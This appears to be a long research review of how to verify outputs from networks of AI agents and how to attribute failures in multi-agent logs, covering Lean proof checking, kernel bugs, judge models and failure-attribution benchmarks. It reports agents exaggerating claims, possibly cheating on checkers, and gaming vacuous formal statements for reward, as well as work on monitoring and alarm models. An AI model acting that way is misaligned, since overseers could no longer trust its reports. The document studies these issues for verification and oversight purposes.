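Some agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. In one case, they plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself, and the numbers again matched the output files. The journal flagged exaggerated claims in about three quarters of its submissions, but the true share may be lower because its text-only referees readily raised objections.

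### How the agents' papers compared with human ones

Ahmad and colleagues compared 202 of the agents' papers with 202 human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models rated the full texts on a 10-point scale, without seeing who had written them.

| Quality | Agents' average score minus humans' |
|---|---|
| Claims match the strength of the evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigor | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
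| Significance | -0.30 |
| Novelty | -0.39 |

The agents' overall advantage over humans in rigor came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones, so the advantage is better evidence for the procedure than for agents in general. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) therefore overgeneralized when it reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than humans'.

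The two judges also read only the text, and the same study found that text-only judges are poor at detecting hidden flaws. A paper that describes its controls in detail will look rigorous to such a judge whether or not the code implements them. The first laboratory's papers may have been more rigorous, but a stronger test would be to rerun both groups' code and count how many of the main results can be reproduced.

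A second comparison covered continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Of 166 human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, benchmark or phenomenon, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. And 76% of the human papers proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing one, compared with 11% of the agent studies. But the human papers had all been accepted at leading conferences, which select for novelty, while the agent studies had passed no similar selection. The true difference is therefore probably smaller than the gaps between these percentages, but larger than the 0.39 points that the Gemini judges gave.

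### How a proof checker works

In mathematics, an external check can cover a whole argument. A formal proof is written in a computer language in enough detail for a program to check every step against the rules of logic. Several programs can do this, and Lean is the most popular among mathematicians. The part of Lean that accepts or rejects a proof is called the kernel.

A proof that the sum of two even numbers, $2k$ and $2m$, is even has to supply a whole number whose double is $2k + 2m$. It supplies $k + m$ and cites a library theorem that $2k + 2m = 2(k + m)$. The kernel confirms that the theorem applies to these numbers and that its result is exactly what the proof needed. If the proof had supplied $k + m + 1$, the kernel would have rejected it, however convincing the author's explanation.

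The kernel doesn't use any information about who wrote a proof. A project listed on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, relies on this to let agents based on Claude, Codex and other models add proofs to a shared library without human review. If an agent has copied a bad idea from its neighbors or is trying to cheat, its proof must pass the same check as any other.

The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in November 2026 is a good example of how much a proof checker can establish. The conjecture is about polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the number of edges on the shortest path between the two corners that are furthest apart. In 1957, Warren Hirsch suggested that the diameter of a polytope with $n$ sides in $d$ dimensions is never more than $n - d$. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, so its limit is three,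 which is exactly its diameter. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded the limit by only about 5%.

Mathematicians then asked whether a weaker limit holds. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture states that the largest possible diameter, $\Delta(d,n)$, is at most some polynomial in $d$ and $n$. This matters for the simplex method, a standard algorithm for planning and scheduling problems, whose textbook form moves from corner to corner along the edges. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls leading an online collaboration in 2010 that tried to settle the conjecture.

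An unreleased OpenAI model wrote a 57-page disproof of the conjecture that a polytope's diameter is bounded by some fixed power of its number of sides. The smallest polytope in its construction has about $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions, far too many for any computer to build and measure. The proof checker Lean could still check the argument because the proof is finite. Huiberts, who studies this field, had not read the proof but believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate.

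Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI has not disclosed what it asked the model to do or how much people guided it. An auditor therefore couldn't say how the proof was produced, or whether one model or many agents wrote it. Mathematicians can still rely on the result, because they can verify this proof without an audit.

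### When the checker itself has a fault

A kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of numbers. Lean accepted it, although it was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), explains that the kernel had failed to check part of a definition. Another researcher reduced the bug to a short proof of a plainly false statement, and Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of the report.

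The false proof also passed an older version of a second checker, nanoda, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had fixed a week earlier. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the kernel's design. Proof checkers, like language models on a panel, can therefore share mistakes if they have a common origin.

Lean's developers responded by making the checkers more independent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that rechecks a proof with the official kernel and four others. One of those four has a machine-checked proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent and the software that runs the checker works correctly. To reduce the risk from faults in that software, a developer used AI to translate the checker into another programming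 language. A fault would now have to affect both versions in the same way to go unnoticed. A rejection by any one checker is a reason to investigate, even if the others accept the proof.

### Does the formal statement match the claim?

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement expresses the intended claim. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats this as a separate check that Lean cannot perform. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ if $n$ is at least 3. Lean's counting numbers include zero, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so a Lean version that omits the word "positive" is false. The omission is natural because Lean's term for counting numbers seems to cover that condition.

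People would notice that mistake quickly, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone stated the theorem for every $n$ that is both at least 3 and less than 3, Lean would accept a one-line proof, since no such $n$ exists. An agent rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to find such shortcuts.

For the Hirsch result, a reader would need to check how the Lean file defines a polytope, its sides, its edges and its diameter. If the definition of an edge left some edges out, walks between corners would look longer than they are, and the conjecture would be easier to disprove. Checking a few definitions is much less work than checking 57 pages of argument, but the definitions can be very long. The AI company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest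 proofs in mathematics. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions.

Readers also need to check which theorem the Lean file proves. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many with Lean code. For about 38 of 290 theorems that came with code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw a Lean file beside a paper might assume so. In another OpenAI paper, on the speed of multiplying matrices, Torres found that the theorem covers methods that use division, while the Lean version covers only methods without it. This gap is smaller, and known mathematics may be enough to close it, but someone has to supply that step.

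People make similar mistakes when they describe formal results in plain language. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a check of 26 Lean files behind claims on the website's pages. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

A true theorem can also come with a faulty written proof. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with the Lean version and found that the two arguments didn't correspond. If the Lean file states the theorem correctly, the theorem still holds. But the Lean file doesn't show that the written argument is correct, so mathematicians who want to reuse a step from the written proof should check that step separately.

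Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, which rules out a perfect automatic translator but doesn't prevent a mathematician from checking a particular statement.

In early December 2026, OpenAI published two disproofs of a famous conjecture about four-dimensional shapes, only one of which had a Lean version. The Lean proof is enough to show that the conjecture is false, but the other argument could still contain an error. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, joked that this other argument might be "nonsense" and began a project to formalize it, although it builds on Morrison's own earlier research.

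### Which claims external checks can settle

A typical report from a network contains several kinds of claim, and external checks settle some much more completely than others. The table starts with the kind they settle best.

| Kind of claim | External check | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Recheck every step with one or more kernels | Whether the formal statement matches the intended claim |
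| Code or calculation | Run it again on the original data, or on hidden tests | Whether the data and tests are right for the claim |
| Citation | Find the source and compare the wording | Whether the passage supports the claim, and whether the source is right |
| Empirical prediction | Do an experiment or wait for the outcome | Whether the result was luck, and whether it applies elsewhere |
| Interpretation | Usually none for the claim as a whole | Whether another explanation fits the facts better |

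Some calculations allow a check as complete as a formal proof. Wesley (2026), in *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment*, describes a network of agents from different model families that worked without a central coordinator. Among other results, it found new ways to arrange 604 equal spheres in 11 dimensions so that all of them touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. Finding such an arrangement is hard, but a short program can check it by measuring the distance between each of the

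$$\frac{604 \times 603}{2} = 182{,}106$$

pairs of sphere centers. With exact coordinates, even rounding errors aren't a concern. The check doesn't show that 605 spheres are impossible, or that nobody had found the arrangement before.

Ordinary software is harder to check than a formal proof, because tests cover only some of the possible inputs. A program that sorts names correctly in 1,000 tests may still fail on a name with an accent. Code therefore ranks below formal proofs unless someone has proved the program correct for every input.

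A program can confirm that a cited paper exists and that a quotation appears in it. Judging whether the paper supports a claim requires reading, but only of the sentence that makes the claim and the paragraph it cites. A claim that no earlier study exists is much harder to check. Torres describes a test by the sociologist René Bekkers in which 15 AI search tools looked for 48 known replication studies on charitable giving. The best tool found about a third, and all 15 together found half. A network's report that it found no earlier work may therefore be accurate even though such work exists.

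Predictions rank below citations because testing them is slow and expensive, although a good experiment is stronger evidence about the world than any citation. Laboratories can usually test only a few predictions, as with the drugs that Co-Scientist proposed. Interpretations rank last. The audit of the system Kosmos suggests a similar order, since scientists found Kosmos's data analysis much more accurate than its interpretations.

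### A procedure that combines several checks

One report can mix these kinds of claim, so it makes sense to check each kind differently. For example, a network's report to a hospital might include the claims that text-message reminders cut missed appointments from 12% to 9% in a group of pilot clinics, that a published trial found a similar effect, and that the hospital should therefore use reminders everywhere.

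The checker first separates the report into individual claims and notes what evidence each one needs. An ordinary program then recalculates the 12% and the 9% from the appointment records. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a research agent designed to make this kind of check easy, with one command that regenerates all its reported numbers, tables and figures without calling a model. The agent also has to record its plan before running an experiment and mark which claims are exploratory. With such a plan from the hospital's network, the checker could see whether the network had tried ten ways of counting missed appointments and reported the one with the most impressive result.

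Next, the checker tests whether the code measures what the report claims. A simple test is to run it on invented data with a known answer. If 10% of patients miss their appointments both with and without reminders, the code should find no difference. If it finds one, it may be removing canceled appointments from only one group. A model can help by reading the code, as the agent editor did, but it should have to name the line with the problem so that someone can test its claim.

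A model judge is useful at the next stage, when the checker turns to the published trial. A program confirms that the paper exists and retrieves the relevant passage. The judge receives the claim and the passage, and assesses whether the passage reports fewer missed appointments among patients who got reminders. It must copy the words that support its answer, and a program confirms that those words are in the passage. This is a much easier task than rating a whole paper's rigor. The judge also has the evidence it needs, unlike the reviewer in the clinic example, which never received the scanned report.

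Microsoft's judge for MAI-DxO had a similarly narrow task, comparing a diagnosis with the known answer, and physicians rarely disagreed with it. Their agreement is weak evidence of how well the same model would judge a diagnosis without the answer.

A person then decides whether the recommendation follows. For example, the pilot clinics may have volunteered because their patients already used text messages, in which case reminders would work less well elsewhere. The earlier checks would not have caught this, because the calculation and the citation could both be right. But if those checks have removed the mechanical errors, the person has more time for this question.

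The judge may send a claim to a person for further checking, but it shouldn't be able to approve a claim that has failed an external check. Otherwise a persuasive explanation could override a failed test.

Anyone who uses a judge should also test it on pairs of broken and corrected examples. The referees at the agents' journal caught 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they objected to the corrected versions almost as often. If the developers had tested only the broken drafts, they might have been satisfied with the referees. If a judge flagged 11 of 16 broken drafts but only one of 16 corrected ones, its objection to a draft would raise the probability of a flaw from 50% to 92%.

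In one project, five AI agents worked on mathematics, software and chip design under one person's direction. According to *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), their proofs first went through a proof checker, and the agents then checked one another's work. Over two weeks in July 2026, the agents numbered the errors they caught, reaching 256. Some were errors that a proof checker can't detect, such as outdated citations and claims that went beyond the measurements. This record is evidence that review is still useful after a formal check, but it can't show how many errors both checks missed.

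### Are external checks too slow and too narrow?

A network can produce ideas much faster than people can test them, and Google DeepMind calls validation the new bottleneck in science. Requiring an external check on every idea could cancel out the time the network saves.

In mathematics, this objection has become much weaker. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's models wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Taylor (2026) gives instructions in *Lean for the working mathematician* that let anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model formalize their own papers.

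Machine-checked proofs still require substantial computing power and human work. The Fermat proof runs to 13 million lines, and the Xena Project's author could compile it only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura warns that the present way of rechecking proofs with other kernels won't scale to the billion-line libraries that some mathematicians are proposing. People still have to read the definitions, and they also want to understand the results, which a certificate doesn't help with. According to Torres, mathematicians have started a joint project to extract a readable argument from a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that exists only in Lean.

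Outside mathematics, cost is a fair concern. Reading code could still be a cheaper way to find a flaw than reviews that don't distinguish good work from bad, even if it costs a hundred times as much per paper. The agents' journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. The editor read three programs in 15 minutes and found a serious problem in every one.

A checker also doesn't have to check every claim. Someone who draws 60 claims at random from a long report and finds no errors can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the claims are wrong. The sample has to be random, since a network that chose which claims to submit could avoid its weak ones. Even a report with a low error rate can be wrong about a claim that matters, so the checker should also examine the claims behind any important decision.

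External checks cover only some kinds of output, even when they are practical to run. Much of the work companies give to agents is advice, summaries and plans, and no program can establish that a plan is wise. Sometimes a checker can test an interpretation by turning it into a prediction. For example, if an agent concludes that reminders caused a drop in missed appointments at a hospital, the hospital could introduce reminders at more clinics in stages. If the agent is right, clinics that start using them next month should see a similar drop, while those that start later should not see it yet.

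When a company makes a decision only once, such as whether to buy a competitor, it can check only part of a network's report. It can confirm that the accounts are accurate and the citations are real, but the advice may still be bad. To judge the advice, the company would have to rely on people who know the industry, and the report should label the advice as opinion.

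## Can a full log show which model caused a failure?

Hidden tests or a proof checker can establish that a network's answer is wrong. To prevent the same failure, a developer also needs to know which agent went wrong and at which step. The MAST taxonomy lists common kinds of failure but doesn't locate the cause in a particular run. Researchers have built tools that locate the cause by analyzing the full trace, usually with another language model. These tools are much better at identifying the agent responsible than the step where the error occurred.

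### What counts as the decisive error

Most of this research looks for the *decisive error*, which is the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, define it through an imagined second run. Keep everything before step $t$ as it was, replace the action at step $t$ with a correct one, and let the agents continue. Let $Z_t$ be 1 if the new run succeeds and 0 if it fails. The decisive error is then

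$$t^* = \min\{t : Z_t = 1\}.$$

If the cause of a failure is defined as the earliest step that could have been changed to make the run succeed, the definition has to cover only mistaken steps. Otherwise the first step of almost any run would qualify, because the first agent could have written down the right answer.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a network had to count the films that two rankings shared. At step 12, one agent retrieved a correct table of the rankings. At step 16, another agent compared them but left out *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in one of the lists. At step 19, the network answered five instead of six. The decisive error is step 16, because the table was correct and the last step only repeated the count.

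If a checker had received the same table and approved the count at step 18, correcting either step 16 or step 18 would have produced the right answer. The definition selects step 16 only because it came first. As in the clinic example, naming the first agent to err doesn't settle which agent the developer should improve.

It is also unclear which model is responsible when an orchestrator tells a worker to use the wrong ranking and the worker obeys. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the instruction if it already contained the error, and to the worker only if the worker introduced a new one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead looks for the earliest deviation from the right course that led to the failure. That deviation can come before the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, so two careful annotators could mark different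 steps if one looked for the first deviation and the other for the step to correct.

Some failures have no single harmful step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer-service runs by single agents. They looked for a database change that had made the customer's goal impossible to achieve, and found one in only 66 runs (11%). In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded. Researchers can label the point where the agent gave up as the error, but that point is by definition near the end of the run. Always choosing the last step, without reading the run, matched the labels 67% to 96% of the time. On failures with a confirmed harmful step, this method did little better than chance.

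### The Who&When benchmark

Shaokun Zhang and colleagues started the field in 2025 with Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 networks. People marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. Software designed the networks behind 126 of the runs, which average about nine steps. The other 58 runs came from hand-built networks and average 52 steps. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. Jin and colleagues found that random guessing picked the right step about 16% of the time on the shorter runs and 6% on the longer ones.

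The 2025 study tried three methods, each with a different weakness. In the simplest, a model reads the whole log at once and names an agent and a step as the source of the failure. The model has the full context, but it often names a step near the error instead of the exact one. When Deng and colleagues repeated the test with a newer model, GLM-5.2, it named the exact step in 17.9% of runs but came within one step in 46.7%. The model may confuse the step that introduced an error with the next one, which repeated it, or it may miscount.

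In the step-by-step method, the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it flags as the error. It examines each step more closely, but it has to decide before seeing whether a later agent fixed the problem. The chance of a false alarm also grows with each step. If the model wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps and the decisive error is at step 30, it will reach that step only $0.95^{29}$, or about 23%, of the time.

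Binary search looks for the error by choosing the half of the log that seems to contain it, then splitting that half again until one step is left. A log of 52 steps needs about six such choices. If each is right 80% of the time, all six will be right only 26% of the time, and the method can't recover from a wrong choice. Early choices are also the hardest, because each half is still long and an error may be in one half while its consequences are in the other.

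Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, reran all three methods with GLM-5.3-Flash. Reading the whole log at once identified the agent at fault most often (61% of runs) but the faulty step least often (10%). Going step by step identified the agent in 47% of runs and the step in 30%, and used about four times as many tokens.

### Replays, hypotheses, votes and alarms

*AgenTracer* (2025) addressed the shortage of labelled failures. It changed one step of a failed run and reran it to see whether the network would then succeed. It also planted errors in runs to produce failures with a known cause. It then used reinforcement learning to train a small model, based on Qwen3-8B, to name the responsible agent and step. The replays only create training data, so the finished model still works by reading a log.

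On Who&When, AgenTracer's model found the exact step in 37.3% of the shorter runs and 20.7% of the longer ones. *AgenTracer* reports that its model beat large commercial models of its time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, by up to 18.18%. According to Jin and colleagues, the trained model isn't public, so other researchers can't run it alongside newer methods.

*VerifyMAS* (2026) starts with a hypothesis about the kind of error, for example that the network lost one of the user's requirements. It checks this hypothesis against the whole log before looking for the agent responsible. This should help with failures that are visible only across many messages, such as a requirement that disappears gradually. The method improved the results of both open and commercial models on Who&When and on Aegis, a benchmark where the task is to name every faulty agent.

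Results on Aegis are usually reported as F1 scores, which give partial credit. If two of six agents are at fault, blaming all six gets an F1 of 50%. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that blaming every agent scored 49.2% on the benchmark, while GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When they required exactly the right set of agents, blaming everyone scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. A higher F1 on Aegis is therefore weak evidence of better diagnosis unless the share of exactly correct answers also rises.

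*POIROT* (2026) tests a method in which the agents themselves diagnose the failure. Each agent assesses its own part, shares its assessment and answers questions from the others. The agents then vote privately on what failed, choosing from a list of hazards based on the network's design. The method was more accurate than a single evaluating model in eight of nine tests, which ran each of three models on Who&When and on two safety-critical simulations called BLAME. In the simulations, the combined vote was also more accurate than the best individual agent. But the method makes many more model calls than a single evaluator does, which may explain part of the gain.

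Finding the cause of a failure afterward can't undo a payment or restore a deleted file. *AgentForesight* (2026) trains a small model to decide after every step whether to continue or raise an alarm. It tests the model on Who&When and on its own collection, AFTraj-2K, which contains both safe runs and failures. An alarm during the run could prevent damage, but the model must judge each step before it's clear whether a later agent would correct it.

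Xu and Gao's results on AFTraj show that the choice of test failures can change which method does better. They compared GPT-4.1 with a simple word-based classifier that saw only the current step. Each raised its first alarm at the right step in 82 of 163 failures. The classifier was right more often on planted errors (65.7% to 48.1%), but GPT-4.1 was right more often on natural failures (54.5% to 20.0%). They tied overall only because two thirds of the test failures were planted, so GPT-4.1 would be much better for a company whose agents' failures occur naturally.

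### The best step-level result

Deng and colleagues' DeFA, using GLM-5.2, has the highest step accuracy reported on the full Who&When benchmark, at 52.7%. It named the right agent in 72.3% of runs. DeFA first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones. It then looks for steps that may have broken the task's requirements and traces their sources and effects. Finally, a model compares the candidates and judges from the log, without rerunning anything, whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed.

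Luo and colleagues' CoLFA is an alternative that uses less compute. It works backward from the final answer, following handoffs between agents and distinctive numbers or phrases that recur. The model then reads the connected steps in detail and only a brief outline of the rest. ReCast instead trains a small network on a language model's internal activations as that model reads the log.

| Method | Exact step, shorter runs | Exact step, longer runs | Exact step, all runs |
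|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 12.7% | 3.4% | 9.8% |
| Binary search | 36.5% | 10.3% | 28.3% |
| Step by step | 35.7% | 19.0% | 30.4% |
| AgenTracer | 37.3% | 20.7% | about 32% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% | 41.6% |
| CoLFA | 54.8% | 29.3% | 46.7% |
| DeFA | not reported separately | not reported separately | 52.7% |

The scores all come from Who&When, but the methods used different underlying models. Luo and colleagues produced the scores in the first three rows and CoLFA's row using GLM-5.3-Flash, and they also gave the model each task's correct answer, which a developer won't always have. With only 184 runs, DeFA's 95% interval is about 45% to 60%, so its lead over CoLFA could be due to chance or to the choice of model.

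Stronger models aren't reliably better at locating errors. CoLFA scored 46.2% with Claude Sonnet 5.5, almost the same as with the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. In *SIRCA*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried their attribution method with five models and also found no clear link between a model's general ability and its accuracy at this task.

An approximate location may be enough for a developer who plans to read that part of the log. DeFA came within three steps of the marked error in 71.7% of runs. The same model reading the whole log at once did so in 68.5%, so the advantage of DeFA's more elaborate method nearly disappears at this tolerance. Both figures make the tools look more precise than they are, because three steps on either side of the error makes a seven-step window, which covers most of a nine-step run.

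Attribution can also be useful when no person reads the result. Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's diagnoses to a system that writes reusable instructions for agents. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's usual procedure.

### Why planted errors are easier to find

Scores are far higher on *Who&When Pro*, which has 12,326 failed runs. To make each one, its developers replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injected an error, so they knew where the failure began. DeFA found the exact step in 80.3% of the 300 runs it was tested on. ReCast, which was trained on other runs from the same benchmark, found it in 91.4% of a larger test set. These scores may overstate how well the methods would work on natural failures, because planted errors can leave traces that natural errors don't.

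Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that scored each step separately, so it couldn't compare a claim with earlier evidence. In the two systems that recorded the agent's reasoning, the classifier found the planted error in 95% and 100% of runs. In one of these systems, the process that planted the error had also left no reasoning after the faulty step, so a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

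Models can learn this shortcut in training. Xu and Gao trained two small models on labels from that system, and both scored at least 99.7%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. They then added plausible reasoning after the error, without changing the error. The trained models lost between 31 and 99 points, while commercial models without this training lost at most 9 points. A developer choosing a tool by benchmark score would have picked the one most likely to fail on real logs.

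### Long logs and their cost

The LongRCA benchmark contains 1,140 natural failures with an average of 156 steps. In half of them, at least 48 steps followed the marked error. In one travel-planning run, an agent recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. Later agents used these figures to plan and check the trip, and one corrected a separate mistake in the food budget. Someone reading this log backward from the end would find several reasonable-looking checks before reaching the original error.

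The best reported step accuracy on LongRCA is 24.1%, from a method that Zhang and colleagues published with the benchmark. The method retrieves suspicious steps in their original wording, along with the instructions behind them, to judge whether an agent introduced an error or inherited it. CoLFA reached 23.6%, only about six runs fewer. Neither method received the correct answers. The five older methods that Zhang and colleagues tried scored between 2.8% and 13.2%. With the same model, those five scored at least 30% on Who&When. The two benchmarks also use different tasks, so log length may not explain the whole drop.

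Cost can matter as much as accuracy if a company wants to examine thousands of failures. Dividing the tokens used per log by the share of correct answers gives the average number of tokens used per correct diagnosis. On LongRCA, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the step-by-step method used 950,000 tokens per log and was right 7.6% of the time, which is more than 12 million tokens per correct diagnosis. CoLFA used 22,400 tokens per log and was right 21.8% of the time, or about 103,000 tokens per correct diagnosis. The company would also have to pay for checking wrong diagnoses, since it wouldn't know in advance which ones were correct.

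### Several causes at once

A step counts as the decisive error only if correcting it alone would have rescued the run. Suppose one agent books a flight for the wrong date and another later enters the wrong passenger name. Correcting either mistake leaves the other in place, so neither step meets the definition, although both mistakes are serious.

Jiang and colleagues tested attribution with multiple causes on 50 runs from telecom network operations. Their method, SIRCA, started its search from the user's complaint included in each run. It found at least one marked cause in 47% of runs. On average, it found 36% of the marked steps, but only about a fifth of the steps it named were correct. Its F1 score was 23.3%, compared with about 21% for a model that read the whole log at once. A user's complaint can narrow the search, but the evidence so far suggests it doesn't help much.

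*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) offers a way to divide responsibility between steps. It reruns an agent from a chosen step, measures how the outcomes change, and shares the credit using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. With two steps, let $v(S)$ be the chance of success after correcting the steps in $S$, and suppose that the run always fails if nobody corrects anything. The first step's share is

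$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v(\{1\}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr].$$

In the flight example, success requires correcting both steps, so $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$ are 0 and each step's share is one half. In the film example with a checker, correcting either step is enough, so $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$ are 1, but each share is still one half. A developer needs to make two repairs in the first case and one in the second, so a report should include the results of the individual corrections as well as the shares.

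### When annotators disagree

Even people who read a complete log often disagree about the cause of a failure. Twenty-two computer science graduate students annotated LongRCA, and Zhang and colleagues compared 310 pairs of labels on runs that more than one student had examined. The labels matched on the responsible agent in 66.1% of pairs and on the exact step in 40.3%. In 38.1% of pairs, the two chosen steps were more than 20 steps apart.

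If every run had one true decisive step, and mistaken annotators rarely chose the same wrong one, a 40% agreement rate between two annotators would mean each was right about 63% of the time, because $0.63^2$ is about 0.40. This is well above the best tool's 24%, so unclear labels probably don't explain most of the tool's errors. Experts also settled the disagreements and excluded 60 of 1,200 runs, some because the cause remained ambiguous. Developers will sometimes face ambiguous failures too, for which no single label is right.

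### Testing a diagnosis by running it again

Replaying a run can test a diagnosis without relying on an annotator's choice of step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished log can't separate a cause from something that merely happened in the same run. They propose restoring the agent to an earlier state, changing only the suspected cause and letting the agent continue.

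Rerunning an agent once after changing a step isn't enough to show that the step caused the failure, because the agent may succeed the second time by luck. Suppose a tester makes changes that have no effect at each of ten harmless steps before the real error, and reruns the agent once after each change. If each rerun has a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%, and the tester would then blame a harmless step.

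*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) addresses this by adding a placebo. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The original agent then continues five times from the replacement and, as the placebo, five times from its original action. If it succeeds four times with the replacement and never with the original, the diagnosis scores 80 points. On 62 failures by single agents in a simulated online shop, the best of 13 leading models, Grok 4.7, averaged 51.3 points, though the differences between models were not statistically significant. Forcing a strong model to change the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points, so always naming the end of the run as the cause, which works well on some benchmarks, doesn't work here.

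This score measures whether a change repairs the run, which isn't always the same as finding the original cause. In the film example, replacing the checker's action could get the full score. That answer may be more useful to a developer who wants working software, but it is incomplete for an auditor who must assign responsibility.

Replays also depend on restoring the earlier state exactly, and even a complete log may not contain everything needed to do that. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this on 24 saved states, using a fixed program in place of a language model and a tool that failed at random. The restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 cases when the tool failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when it failed 20% of the time. The software had not saved its position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when the tool failed, and restoring that position removed every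 difference. Comparing the restored copies would not have revealed the problem, because they all matched.

Canale and Soulis built a simulation without randomness and confirmed that every replayed observation matched the original. A network that searches the live web can't be replayed exactly unless it saves every page, and commercial models can give different answers to the same input. A developer can still run the original and changed versions many times and compare how often each succeeds, but this costs more and takes longer.

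A model that explains failures well may be poor at preventing them. In another part of their study, Canale and Soulis had five models supervise runs without knowing how they would end. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor could allow the action or replace it, but could intervene only once per run. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished failures but the worst of the five as a supervisor. On the same runs, it scored 14.5 points lower when supervising than when diagnosing the failure afterward.

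## What can an auditor learn when the full log is missing?

Tracing an error through a failed run, or replaying the run, requires a log of what each agent read and wrote. A developer who operates the whole network can keep such a log, but an outside auditor may have only the final answer or short reports from the companies that took part.

### Why logs go missing

Suppose a retailer's agent orders parts from a supplier's agent, which books delivery with a carrier's agent. Each company logs only its own agent. If the wrong parts arrive, an auditor needs records from all three companies, but each has reasons to withhold its records, which contain prices, customer data and evidence of its mistakes.

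Even if all three cooperate, someone has to combine the records, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes as matching logs across agents, clocks and organizations. If the carrier's clock runs two minutes fast, the supplier will seem to have received the carrier's reply before the carrier sent it. The agents' planning is also spread over many separate contexts, so no single log contains all the reasoning behind a decision, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

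Text also gets separated from its log. *When Only the Final Text Survives* gives the ordinary example of someone pasting an agent's output into an email or a report. Companies may redact logs to protect personal data or delete them to save storage. In some experimental networks, the agents exchange internal vectors, so even a complete log has no messages a person can read.

### Logs without the agents' inputs

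Some logs, such as those in the Who&When benchmark, contain what the agents wrote but not everything they read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of the benchmark's failures from the agents' outputs alone.

Chen and colleagues collected 220 new failures from three systems, one of which was a single agent with several components. For each step they recorded the full input, including the prompt, the earlier messages the agent could see and anything the software had added. They then had another agent look for the cause of each failure, using all or part of the log.

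| Log available | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | 66% | 30% |
| Without the description of the system and its settings | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

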